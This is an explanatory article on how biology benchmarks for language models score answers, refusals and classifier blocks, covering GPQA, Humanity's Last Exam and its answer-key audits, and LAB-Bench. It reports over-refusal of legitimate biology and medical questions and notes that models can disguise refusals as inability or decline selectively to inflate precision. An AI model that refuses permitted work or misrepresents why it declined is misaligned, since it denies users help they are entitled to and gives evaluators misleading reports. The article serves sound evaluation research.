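# Biology benchmarks for language models and what their scores measure

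## How a biology benchmark turns answers and refusals into a score

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of questions or research tasks, called items, for judging how much a language model knows about the life sciences and can do in them. Software called the harness gives the model the items and any tools the test allows, then records its answers. A grader marks the answers, and whoever ran the test publishes a number, usually a percentage.

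Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, distinguish knowledge benchmarks, which test what a model knows, often with multiple-choice questions, from applied benchmarks, which set tasks closer to research, such as interpreting a laboratory protocol. Refusal benchmarks measure whether a model responds at all. Trials with human volunteers measure uplift, which is how much a model's help improves people's performance.

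A model's percentage score is fairly easy to interpret if the model attempts nearly every question. Some current models refuse a sizeable part of a biology test on safety grounds, and their published scores then depend heavily on how the tester handles the refusals.

### How experts write items and graders mark them

Benchmark items come from many sources. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 43.3% included new items written by hand, 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks, and 31.2% included items generated by a language model. Many combined these methods. For BioTIER, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and a prompt entered the set only if reviewers reached consensus on it over three rounds. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on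 scientists' real requests, includes a short survey of the field that singles out *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which turned scientists' edits to published laboratory protocols into 149 tasks. Its mix of tasks therefore comes from practice rather than from an item writer's idea of it.

Multiple choice is the simplest format to grade, because a program only has to compare the chosen letter with a key. But with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing always beats leaving a blank if a blank earns nothing. Open-response questions remove this advantage by giving the model no options to choose from. When *LABBench2* (2026) replaced the LAB-Bench suite of research tasks, models' accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, but the new tasks were also more realistic in other ways, so the change of format accounts for only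 part of the drop.

A second language model usually grades open responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. BenchBench-Protocol gives the grading model one criterion at a time so that each mark depends only on that criterion. In *FrontierScience* (2026), the rubric for a research problem is worth ten points, and the grading model is told to follow it even where the rubric seems wrong. This keeps the grader from substituting its own opinion, but any mistake in the rubric carries over into every model's score. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) marked everything against fixed answer keys instead of using model graders, to keep a judge's biases out of the results.

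A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer works, for example by simulating the design it describes. It can accept a correct solution that the item writer never thought of. Many automatic graders instead compare the model's output with a stored answer, and they can be strict about form. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of long bioinformatics tasks, requires a multiple-choice answer to match the listed option in spelling and punctuation. If the grader cannot score an attempt, the model receives the reason and an instruction to fix it. Without a step like this, the score would not distinguish a formatting error from a lack of knowledge.

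### What a score can be evidence of

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. They found that only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered evidence of it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, give the example of ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench that asks models to find artificial errors inserted into public laboratory protocols. It is unclear how closely those errors resemble the ones people make in the laboratory, and a person working there could look up the correct protocol.

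To make a model's score easier to interpret, testers often add a human baseline, the score of people who took the same items under stated conditions. An expert answering questions in her own speciality with internet access provides a different baseline from a student working from memory. Only 32.4% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with people.

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that most public multiple-choice tests relevant to biological risk had saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but had since clearly surpassed the experts. A high score can also come from contamination, which means that test items were in the model's training data, so the model may be recalling answers to questions meant to test its reasoning.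 Bean and colleagues note that reusing old questions raises this risk.

Ho and Berg took a low score on these tests as a good sign that a model added little danger, but found a high score ambiguous because laboratory work has complications that the questions leave out. A model that refuses questions it could have answered will also score poorly, so refusals make a low score less reassuring.

### Why biology draws refusals

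Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. For example, vaccine researchers need methods for measuring the amount of a pathogen in a sample, but Marshall and colleagues class detailed information about these methods as having notable potential for misuse. They estimate that only a tiny fraction of the biomedical literature is relevant to catastrophic misuse. But that fraction has no clear boundary, and it shares organisms, techniques and vocabulary with much ordinary science.

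Developers train models to decline certain requests and place filters around the models. Strict safeguards cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless and legitimate requests, while lax ones let dangerous requests through. Developers have made very different choices about how strict to be, so the share of a biology test that is effectively blocked can differ considerably between models. Refusals have a larger effect on long tasks. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design project ends the whole run, because each step feeds the next.

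### Four kinds of non-answer

An **abstention** is a non-answer given because the model does not know or lacks information. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, testers removed the images from questions that needed them, and some OpenAI models returned an empty answer with a note that the figure was missing. The benchmark marks these sensible abstentions wrong. Abstentions can also be hard to recognise automatically. The model that detects them in *AbstentionBench* (2025) was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

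**A refusal written by the model** is a statement that it will not help on safety grounds. Roughly, a refusal means the model should not answer, while an abstention means it cannot. Weidener and colleagues record the stated reason to separate the two, though it may not be the real reason, since a model can present a refusal as inability. Their scale runs from full compliance through partial help and deflection to open refusal, with a last level for outputs that are off-topic, cut short or empty for reasons unrelated to safety.

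**A classifier block** is a refusal imposed by a separate system that screens the prompt or the output. The model may never have begun an answer, or it may have written a good one that the classifier stopped. Okonkwo and colleagues examined 305 items from a specialist medical examination that had returned a stop code for refusal. The response text was empty for 266 of them, and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. A block therefore gives even less information about the model's knowledge than a refusal the model wrote itself.

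**An empty or failed response** has a technical cause, such as a time-out, a cut-off reply or output that the grader cannot parse. A classifier block can also arrive as empty text, so a tester needs to save the stop code or error message along with the text to tell the two apart.

Benchmarks differ in how they classify empty replies. BioTIER counts an empty reply with no recoverable reasoning as a refusal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which separates the model's own refusals from the provider's blocks, counts a run that leaves no output as not blocked. Definitions can also vary within one paper. The methods section of RefusalBench defines its main refusal rate as open refusals plus non-responsive outputs, while the results section uses open refusals plus deflections. The two definitions give similar overall rates, 30.4% and 30.2%, but the gap could be large for a single model with many failed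 calls.

### From answers to a number

Most of what follows needs only three quantities. The answer rate, *a*, is the share of items that the tested model itself answers. Accuracy on answered items, *p*, is the share of those answers that are correct. Some services pass blocked items to a fallback, a second and usually weaker model, whose accuracy on those items is *q*.

The end-to-end score is correct answers divided by all items, with every non-answer counted as wrong:

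end-to-end score = *a* · *p*

The blended score adds the fallback's correct answers to the tested model's:

blended score = *a* · *p* + (1 − *a*) · *q*

In a hypothetical test of 100 items, a model answers 60 and gets 54 right. Classifiers block the other 40, which go to a fallback that gets 32 right. The share of items the model answers, *a*, is therefore 0.6, its accuracy on those items, *p*, is 0.9, and the fallback's accuracy, *q*, is 0.8.

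| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered items | 54 / 60 | 90% |
| End-to-end score | 54 / 100 | 54% |
| Blended score | (54 + 32) / 100 | 86% |
| Lowest possible score on all items | (54 + 0) / 100 | 54% |
| Highest possible score on all items | (54 + 40) / 100 | 94% |

A press release could accurately report any of these three scores. The 54% is what a user gets from this model alone with its safeguards on. The 86% is the score of a service made of two models, so reporting it as the first model's score credits that model with the second's correct answers. The 90% is the model's score on the 60 items that its safeguards did not block.

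None of these scores is what the model would have scored on all 100 items had it answered everything. That score is *a* · *p* + (1 − *a*) · *u*, where *u* is the accuracy it would have had on the 40 items it did not answer, which is unknown. Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the missing score lies between *a* · *p* and *a* · *p* + (1 − *a*), here between 54% and 94%. Survey researchers know this problem well, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that when some outcomes are missing and nothing is known about why, the data place an average like this one only within a range as wide as the missing share. A longer test does not narrow the range, because it adds refusals as well as answers. If a model refuses 2% of items, the range is two points wide and hardly matters, but at 40% it is the most important fact about the result.

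A benchmark that reports a single score must decide how to count non-answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point about abstentions in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, and the same arithmetic applies to refusals. Ordinary accuracy counts a non-answer as an error. JMed48k follows that rule so that a system cannot raise its score by skipping hard items, whereas BioSecBench-Refusal excludes refused and failed runs from the denominator of its pass rate. Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first is more accurate on the questions it answers, but its accuracy over all questions is 4.95%, compared with 72% for the second. The paper therefore reports both the answer rate and the error rate among answers, and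 compares methods only at the same answer rate.

### Why 90% is not the missing score

The 90% would be a fair estimate for all 100 items if the refused ones were like a random draw from the test. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random, and Manski argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is particularly hard to defend here because a safety classifier reacts to content. Suppose the 60 answered items were mostly ecology and plant science and the 40 blocked ones mostly virology. The 90% would then mainly reflect ecology and plant science. If the model would have got only half of the blocked items right, its score on the whole test would be 74%.

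Real refusals cluster in certain kinds of question. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the model's scores changed sharply with its refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues examined its refusals on questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Basic-science questions from the first stage of the exam made up 92.3% of the questions it refused and 45.1% of those it answered.

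Refusals can bias accuracy on the answered questions in either direction, depending on how hard the refused questions are. If a classifier blocks questions with advanced technical detail, it removes hard ones, and accuracy on the rest is too high. A classifier triggered by pathogen names may instead remove easy textbook questions, which makes accuracy too low. Comparing two models only on questions that both answered is fairer, but it omits the subjects that either model refused.

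A reader can narrow the range by accepting further assumptions that the test did not check. If the items in the invented test have four options each and the model would do at least as well as chance on the blocked ones, the lower limit rises from 54% to 64%. If the model would do at least as well on the blocked items as its weaker fallback did, the lower limit rises to 86%. This is the blended score, treated as a minimum for the model rather than as the model's own score.

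It is better to obtain the missing answers. This is fairly easy for abstentions. *I-CALM* (2026) lets a model decline a question and then asks for its best guess anyway, which shows whether it was right to decline. A second request is much less likely to get past a safety classifier. In that case the tester needs a safeguards-off variant, a version of the model without its refusal training or its classifiers, and access to one usually depends on the developer.

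## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam as examination questions in biology

The simplest biology benchmarks resemble a written examination in which each question has one accepted answer. Developers often quote scores on two of them when they release a model. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) covers biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects. Biology makes up a small part of each, and the two tests differ greatly in how their questions were chosen.

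### How GPQA's designers tested its questions on people

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023. Specialists who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote four-option questions in their own fields. A second specialist answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the revision. Skilled people from other fields then tried the question with unrestricted access to the web. The designers wanted these people to fail, because a question that an outsider can answer by searching does not test expertise.

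The specialists who checked the questions scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they later recognised. The outsiders scored 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average. The gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. The specialists' score is harder to interpret, because an answer marked wrong can mean a hard question or a faulty answer key.

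GPQA comes in three versions. The extended set contains nearly all the questions the designers collected, the main set leaves out weaker ones, and the Diamond set contains roughly those that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

| Version | All items | Biology items | Biology's share | 95% margin for a biology score of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | 105 | 19% | ±7 points |
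| Main | 448 | 78 | 17% | ±8 points |
| Diamond | 198 | 19 | 10% | ±16 points |

Diamond leaves out more than four-fifths of the biology questions in the extended set, compared with about three-fifths of the physics and chemistry questions combined. Given the selection rule, either specialists disagreed more often about the biology questions or non-specialists found more of the answers online.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA's Diamond version. Their best models had passed 90% on it by the end of 2025, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. The overall score is also a poor measure of biology knowledge, because a model could get all 19 biology questions wrong and everything else right and still score 90.4%.

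### What a score on 19 questions is worth

A tester could publish the biology score separately, but it would be very imprecise. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 85% on 19 items, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/19), or 8.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 16 points, either way, from 69% to 101%.

This formula can give an impossible upper limit because it is an approximation that works badly in small samples. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that always stays between 0 and 100%, runs from about 62% to 94% for a model with 16 correct answers out of 19. That range includes both scores that most readers would call mediocre and scores they would call excellent.

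Running the test several times helps less than one might expect. Part of the uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on different days. The rest comes from the choice of questions, since another 19 might have suited the model better or worse. With *k* runs, the squared standard error is approximately

(variance between questions)/*n* + (variance between runs)/(*n* · *k*)

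and more runs reduce only the second term. If a quarter of the total variance came from differences between runs, ten runs would narrow the margin from 16 points to about 14. Ten runs of 19 questions are still 19 questions.

Refusals appeared on GPQA in 2026. The biology set is so small that counting two refusals as errors would lower the biology score by more than ten points.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the questions models failed

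In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a larger test than GPQA. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. One ecology question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

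The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) later published a journal version of the HLE paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It puts biology and medicine at 11% of the questions, or about 275, and mathematics at 41%. HLE therefore has many more biology questions than any version of GPQA, and a score of 50% on them would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

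GPQA's designers used people to find hard questions, whereas HLE's organisers used models. Before a contributor could submit a question, the system tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only questions on two more OpenAI models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and about 13,000 questions passed this screen. Reviewers and organisers then chose the final set from these.

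The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. They mainly judged whether a question was difficult, precise and closed-ended. Contributors also had incentives to write questions that the models would get wrong. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

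Early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were very low because questions were included only if models of that generation failed them. Scores on the biology and medicine questions ranged from 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 to 10.4% for o1, and three of the six models with published scores on the full biology and medicine set scored below 5.5%. Because of the screening, these scores should not be taken as a measure of how well the models knew biology. Later models' scores are more informative, although they are hard to compare directly with those of the models used for screening. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports 25.3% for GPT-5 on the whole exam and states that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

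HLE's grading instructions treat a refusal as an incorrect answer. A second model compares each response with the key and records "None" if it finds no final answer, which counts as incorrect. HLE accuracy therefore depends on whether a model answers as well as on whether its answers are right. The grader is also instructed to extract the tested model's stated confidence and to enter 100% if the response gives none, so a written refusal without a confidence figure would be recorded as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. This would raise the model's calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence departs from actual accuracy, even though the model had made no claim.

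### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed problems in HLE while testing them. In July 2025 it published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. The audit covered 321 text-only questions, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). A literature-search agent called Crow looked for evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also assessed the answers.

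In an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure, but "wrong" is a stronger claim than the audit's finding that published evidence conflicts with the answers.

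One disputed HLE question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen to eat. The official answer is nectar, and the question writer cited several papers in support, but FutureHouse could not find a source for this. It found a study of stomach contents from snakeflies and their relatives that reported aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. The question writer may know of an observation that FutureHouse missed. Even so, a well-read entomologist could reasonably reject the official answer and be marked wrong.

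The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam ran two rounds of auditing before release. In each round, people outside the project worked through a sample of questions, and the question writers could answer their objections. The sample was 300 questions per round according to Phan and colleagues, but 200 in the journal version. Both report a final disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers commissioned another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement of about 18%.

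The Humanity's Last Exam organisers replied that FutureHouse had relied on too few reviewers. When they counted a question as disputed after a single expert objected, the share of disputed questions in their own review rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question, which others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments, which no literature search could confirm. The organisers added that the correct answer to some multiple-choice questions is the most plausible of the listed options, whereas outside reviewers had looked for an answer that would be right without the options.

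These are fair points about method, and they explain part of the gap between the two audits, but the remaining problem is not small. If 18% of the keys were wrong, a biologist who knew every true answer would score about 82%. At FutureHouse's rate, she would score about 71%. A model that scored well above such a ceiling would have to be reproducing wrong answers, which would suggest that it had access to the key. The defence based on unpublished experiments also has a drawback, since readers cannot tell a model's mistake from the author's when no outside expert can check the question.

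### Why a test of failure collects wrong answer keys

HLE's screen treated every mismatch between a model's answer and the answer key as a sign of difficulty. But a mismatch can also occur because the key is wrong, and the screen could not distinguish the two cases. If the author of an easy question records the wrong answer, a capable model tends to give the right one, which the screen counts as a failure, and the question goes forward.

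Suppose that a share *f* of all attempts has a faulty key and that models almost never match a faulty key by accident. Nearly all of these questions then pass. If the screen passes a share *r* of all attempts, the share of faulty keys among the survivors is approximately

share of faulty keys after screening = *f* / *r*

About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, so the pass rate *r* was close to 0.19. If the share of attempts with a faulty key, *f*, was 5%, the share after screening would be about 27%. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody measured *f*, some contributors probably submitted several versions of one question, and later human review must have removed some errors. Still, screening can leave a large share of faulty keys even when question authors are fairly careful.

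Better screening models raise the share of faulty questions among those that pass, because they answer more of the sound questions correctly and so screen them out, while the faulty ones still pass. If only 10% of attempts passed, the same 5% with faulty keys would make up half of the questions that passed.

Humanity's Last Exam encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding answer options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is a sensible way to remove lucky guesses, but each revision gives the contributor another chance to introduce an ambiguity, and models also fail ambiguous questions.

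GPQA ran a similar risk of keeping questions with wrong official answers, because non-experts would fail those questions too. Its Diamond set is partly protected because two specialists had to arrive at the official answer. That rule also excludes sound questions that are too difficult for most specialists, which are the questions HLE's organisers most wanted.

### What corrected versions change

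*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all of Humanity's Last Exam rather than one subject. The team works at Alibaba and included the company's Qwen models among those it tested. Specialists examined each problem, its answer and its author's reasoning separately, and several models attempted each problem eight times to help flag suspicious cases. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts then independently proposed repairs to others, and the team chose the best version or combined several, certifying 1,143 corrected questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

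Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, more than 92% of the problem statements were valid but 38.2% of the answers were not, which is an unusual pattern. Zhai and colleagues classified the faults in answers to the biology questions they repaired, and 97.2% were incorrect rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. In one medical question, the answer key placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The correct location was the midbrain, where that nerve originates. This is ordinary neuroanatomy, so the question was hard for models only because its key was wrong.

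After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 40.4% to 48.2%. On the subset whose problem or answer the team had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Biology, medicine and physics had some of the largest gains. The faulty questions had lowered the scores of all seven models in the results table, but correcting them did not change the models' order. The original exam is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much biology any of them knows.

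The size of the gains calls for some caution because the models that suggested repairs could see earlier model answers. Although human experts made the final decision, the corrected keys may favour answers that models tend to give, which would raise scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy. FutureHouse released its own vetted selection, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and HLE's organisers announced HLE-Rolling, which they intend to update as people report errors. An HLE score now means little unless the tester names the version, since using a different version can change it by ten points.

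### Twenty-seven models on eight biology tests

A single exam cannot show whether models are improving in biology generally or only on its own questions. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of questions, with ten runs per benchmark. The sets included the biology parts of GPQA, MMLU (an older multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and WMDP (which covers knowledge relevant to misuse). Justen also used parts of LAB-Bench, PubMedQA, whose questions concern the abstracts of biomedical papers, and the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. The best score on the virology questions more than quadrupled.

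The best models more than doubled their scores on GPQA's biology questions, LAB-Bench's protocol questions and LAB-Bench's CloningScenarios, a set of multi-step problems about assembling DNA. Without tools, they passed the published expert scores on the GPQA biology questions, CloningScenarios and the virology questions. Several also matched or exceeded the expert level on WMDP biology.

To compare tests of different difficulty, Justen put each result on a scale set by the experts:

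normalised score = (model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

On this scale, 0 means equal to the experts and 1 means a perfect score. A model that scored 85% on a test where experts scored 65% would receive 0.57. The scale magnifies small differences on tests where experts do well, because it divides by the gap between the expert score and a perfect score. Any weakness in the human baseline also affects the result. On GPQA, "expert level" means the score of the specialists who checked the questions. They were working on unfamiliar questions whose answer key was sometimes in doubt.

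Justen found that chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before answering, did not substantially improve scores over simply asking the question. This was unexpected, since the technique often helps in mathematics. The extended reasoning built into o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did raise scores. One possible explanation for the prompting result is that many biology questions depend on a fact that the model either has or lacks, and writing out the steps cannot supply it. But this would not explain why extended reasoning helped, so the result is better evidence about prompts than about whether biology questions require reasoning.

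Scores on PubMedQA, MMLU biology and WMDP biology levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign of saturation and of errors in the questions, and the audits found the same kind of ceiling in HLE. When strong models from several companies all stop improving at a similar score, errors in the answer keys are a more likely cause than a shared gap in knowledge.

The ten runs make each model's average on these particular questions more reliable, but they do not correct for small subsets, faulty answer keys, or refusals, which a model may repeat in every run. The rise in the best scores over more than two years is therefore stronger evidence than the exact order of models on the virology and WMDP questions, where refusals can lower a cautious model's score the most.

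### What examination questions leave out

A high score on a sound exam shows that a model can recall specialised facts and combine them to reach an answer that somebody already knows. This ability is a substantial part of scientific competence. Non-experts who attempted GPQA's questions could not make up for lacking it with half an hour on the web, but models can now answer such questions without searching.

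The exam format excludes much of biologists' work. HLE's organisers told reviewers to give a score of zero to questions of the form "Explain why" or "Provide a theory that explains", because a grader cannot mark the answers against a short key. Biologists spend much of their time on such questions. They also decide which experiment to run, judge whether a strange result is a discovery or a contaminated sample, and change plans when a method fails. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has a known answer, and the task ends when the model gives it. HLE's organisers acknowledge that a high score would show expert performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

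HLE also bans content related to weapons of mass destruction. This should keep out some of the questions that models are most likely to refuse, so refusals may affect its biology score less than they would affect a score on a virology test. The ban also means that the score provides little evidence about the areas of biology where developers apply their strictest safeguards.

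## LAB-Bench and LABBench2 as tests of research tasks

FutureHouse released *LAB-Bench* (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) in 2024 to test models on looking things up, reading figures, handling DNA sequences and working out why an experiment failed, which take up much of a biologist's working day. It has 2,457 questions in eight categories. All are multiple choice because FutureHouse did not then trust models to grade free answers in most of the categories.

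Five of LAB-Bench's eight categories test whether a model can find or read information in research papers (LitQA2), their supplementary files (SuppQA), their figures (FigQA), their tables (TableQA) and biological databases (DbQA). SeqQA covers DNA and protein sequences, and ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols. The last category, Cloning Scenarios, has 41 questions, each of which FutureHouse expected to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. FutureHouse published 80% of the benchmark's questions and kept the rest private so it could check whether later models had been trained on the public ones.

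### Literature, sequence and protocol items

A literature item is about a detail reported in one paper. For example, if a study deleted a yeast gene and measured growth at 37 °C, the question might be how much growth slowed, with several amounts to choose from. General knowledge of yeast is not enough to answer it. A biologist would find the paper and read the result, but a model without a search tool has to rely on what it retained from training, or guess.

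A sequence item could show a few thousand letters of DNA with two free ends and ask how many pieces would remain after the enzyme EcoRI cut it wherever the letters GAATTC occur. If there were two cutting sites, the answer would be three. The biology is simple, but it is hard to scan the letters without missing a site, so biologists use software to do it. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), on an AI agent for bioinformatics, lists other tasks of this type, such as finding open reading frames (stretches that could encode a protein) and calculating GC content (the share of letters that are G or C).

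The writer of a protocol question takes a published protocol, changes or removes a step, and describes the bad result. The model has to pick the change that would fix the protocol. For example, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard method of copying DNA, begins by heating the DNA to about 95 °C to separate its two strands. If the altered protocol heats it only to 65 °C, the strands stay together and the reaction yields almost nothing. The correct option restores the original temperature. The model has to work out what caused the bad result, although the list of options leaves it far fewer causes to consider.

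### Accuracy, precision and coverage

Each LAB-Bench question also has an "insufficient information" option, which a model can choose to decline the question. LAB-Bench therefore reports the three measures from the first section, but under different names. Coverage is the answer rate *a*, precision is the accuracy on answered items *p*, and accuracy is their product, the end-to-end score.

Suppose a model without a search tool declines 80 of 100 literature questions, answers the 20 for which it learned something relevant in training, and gets 12 of them right. Its coverage is 20%, its precision 60% and its accuracy 12%. A second model that guesses at random among four options on every question would have an accuracy of about 25%. Accuracy alone would therefore rank the second model higher, even though the first is the better research assistant.

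Real models differ in this way too. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of general factual knowledge, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave sound descriptions of 38.8% of the subjects in its questions. Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions in 30.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. But declining also leaves questions unanswered, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half of the questions in that test.

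### Biologists with tools against models without them

In 2024, every model that FutureHouse tested fell well short of the human experts in every category, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly exceeded their precision on TableQA. Precision does not penalise a model for declining to answer.

The experts could use any tools except AI chat tools, while the models had no tools. FutureHouse attributed the low scores on LitQA2, SuppQA, DbQA and SeqQA partly to this difference, and expected models with the right tools to do much better. A model that cannot open a database is right to decline a question for lack of information, but doing so lowers its coverage and therefore its accuracy. The low score then reflects the model's lack of access more than its ability in biology.

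FigQA, TableQA and ProtocolQA are a fairer comparison because the model receives everything it needs. Most models still did much worse than people on these tasks. On FigQA, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance, which is good evidence that models of that generation could not read scientific figures.

FutureHouse cautions that some models achieved better-than-chance precision on the Cloning Scenarios by declining the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones, without being able to work out any of the answers. If a model can rule out two of four options and then picks at random, its precision averages 50%. Precision can therefore overstate the ability of a model that chooses its questions well, and guessing can inflate accuracy too.

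The second caveat is that the scenarios were so laborious that the human evaluators often did not think them worth the time. FutureHouse warned that the resulting baseline might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. Justen's comparison of 27 models found that models have since passed this baseline, but that is weak evidence that they are better at cloning than a biologist who needs the experiment to work.

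### Charging for wrong answers

LAB-Bench separately reports how often a model declines to answer, but it gives no credit for declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for answering "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

Their remedy is an old one in school examinations, namely to charge for mistakes. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected score from answering is

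*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when the model's confidence *c* exceeds the threshold *t*, so the model should answer only in that case. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is −0.6 points, so the model should decline.

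Over a whole test, the rule can reverse a ranking. A model might face 100 questions, with a 95% chance of getting each of 50 right and a 30% chance on each of the others. It can answer all 100 or decline the 50 it is less likely to get right.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold *t* | Expected score, answering all 100 | Expected score, answering only the surer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
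| 1 point | 0.5 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 points | 0.75 | −50 | 40 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every cell. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in the instructions, because otherwise the instructions don't specify how cautious a model should be, and developers cannot agree on which model is best. On LAB-Bench too, a developer who tells its model always to pick the most likely option will get a higher accuracy than one who lets the model decline to answer.

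*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule with a penalty of one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The benchmark has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including health and science, and models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, expressed as a percentage of all questions. Partly correct answers score zero.

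When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but it answered 81% of the remaining questions incorrectly, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly, made far fewer errors and had the highest score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Scores have since risen, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* gives 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7.

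One weakness of the rule, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth at launch. However, every tested model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

### Refusals that look like missing information

The "insufficient information" option makes it easy for a model to present a refusal as inability, because only the chosen letter is graded. LAB-Bench's coverage therefore does not distinguish abstentions from refusals, so low coverage on, say, protocols for growing viruses could reflect either. In AA-Omniscience, a written refusal that contains no answer would presumably be classed as "not attempted" and score zero, which is better than the score for a wrong answer. Scoring that rewards abstention therefore also rewards refusal, unless the tester separates them.

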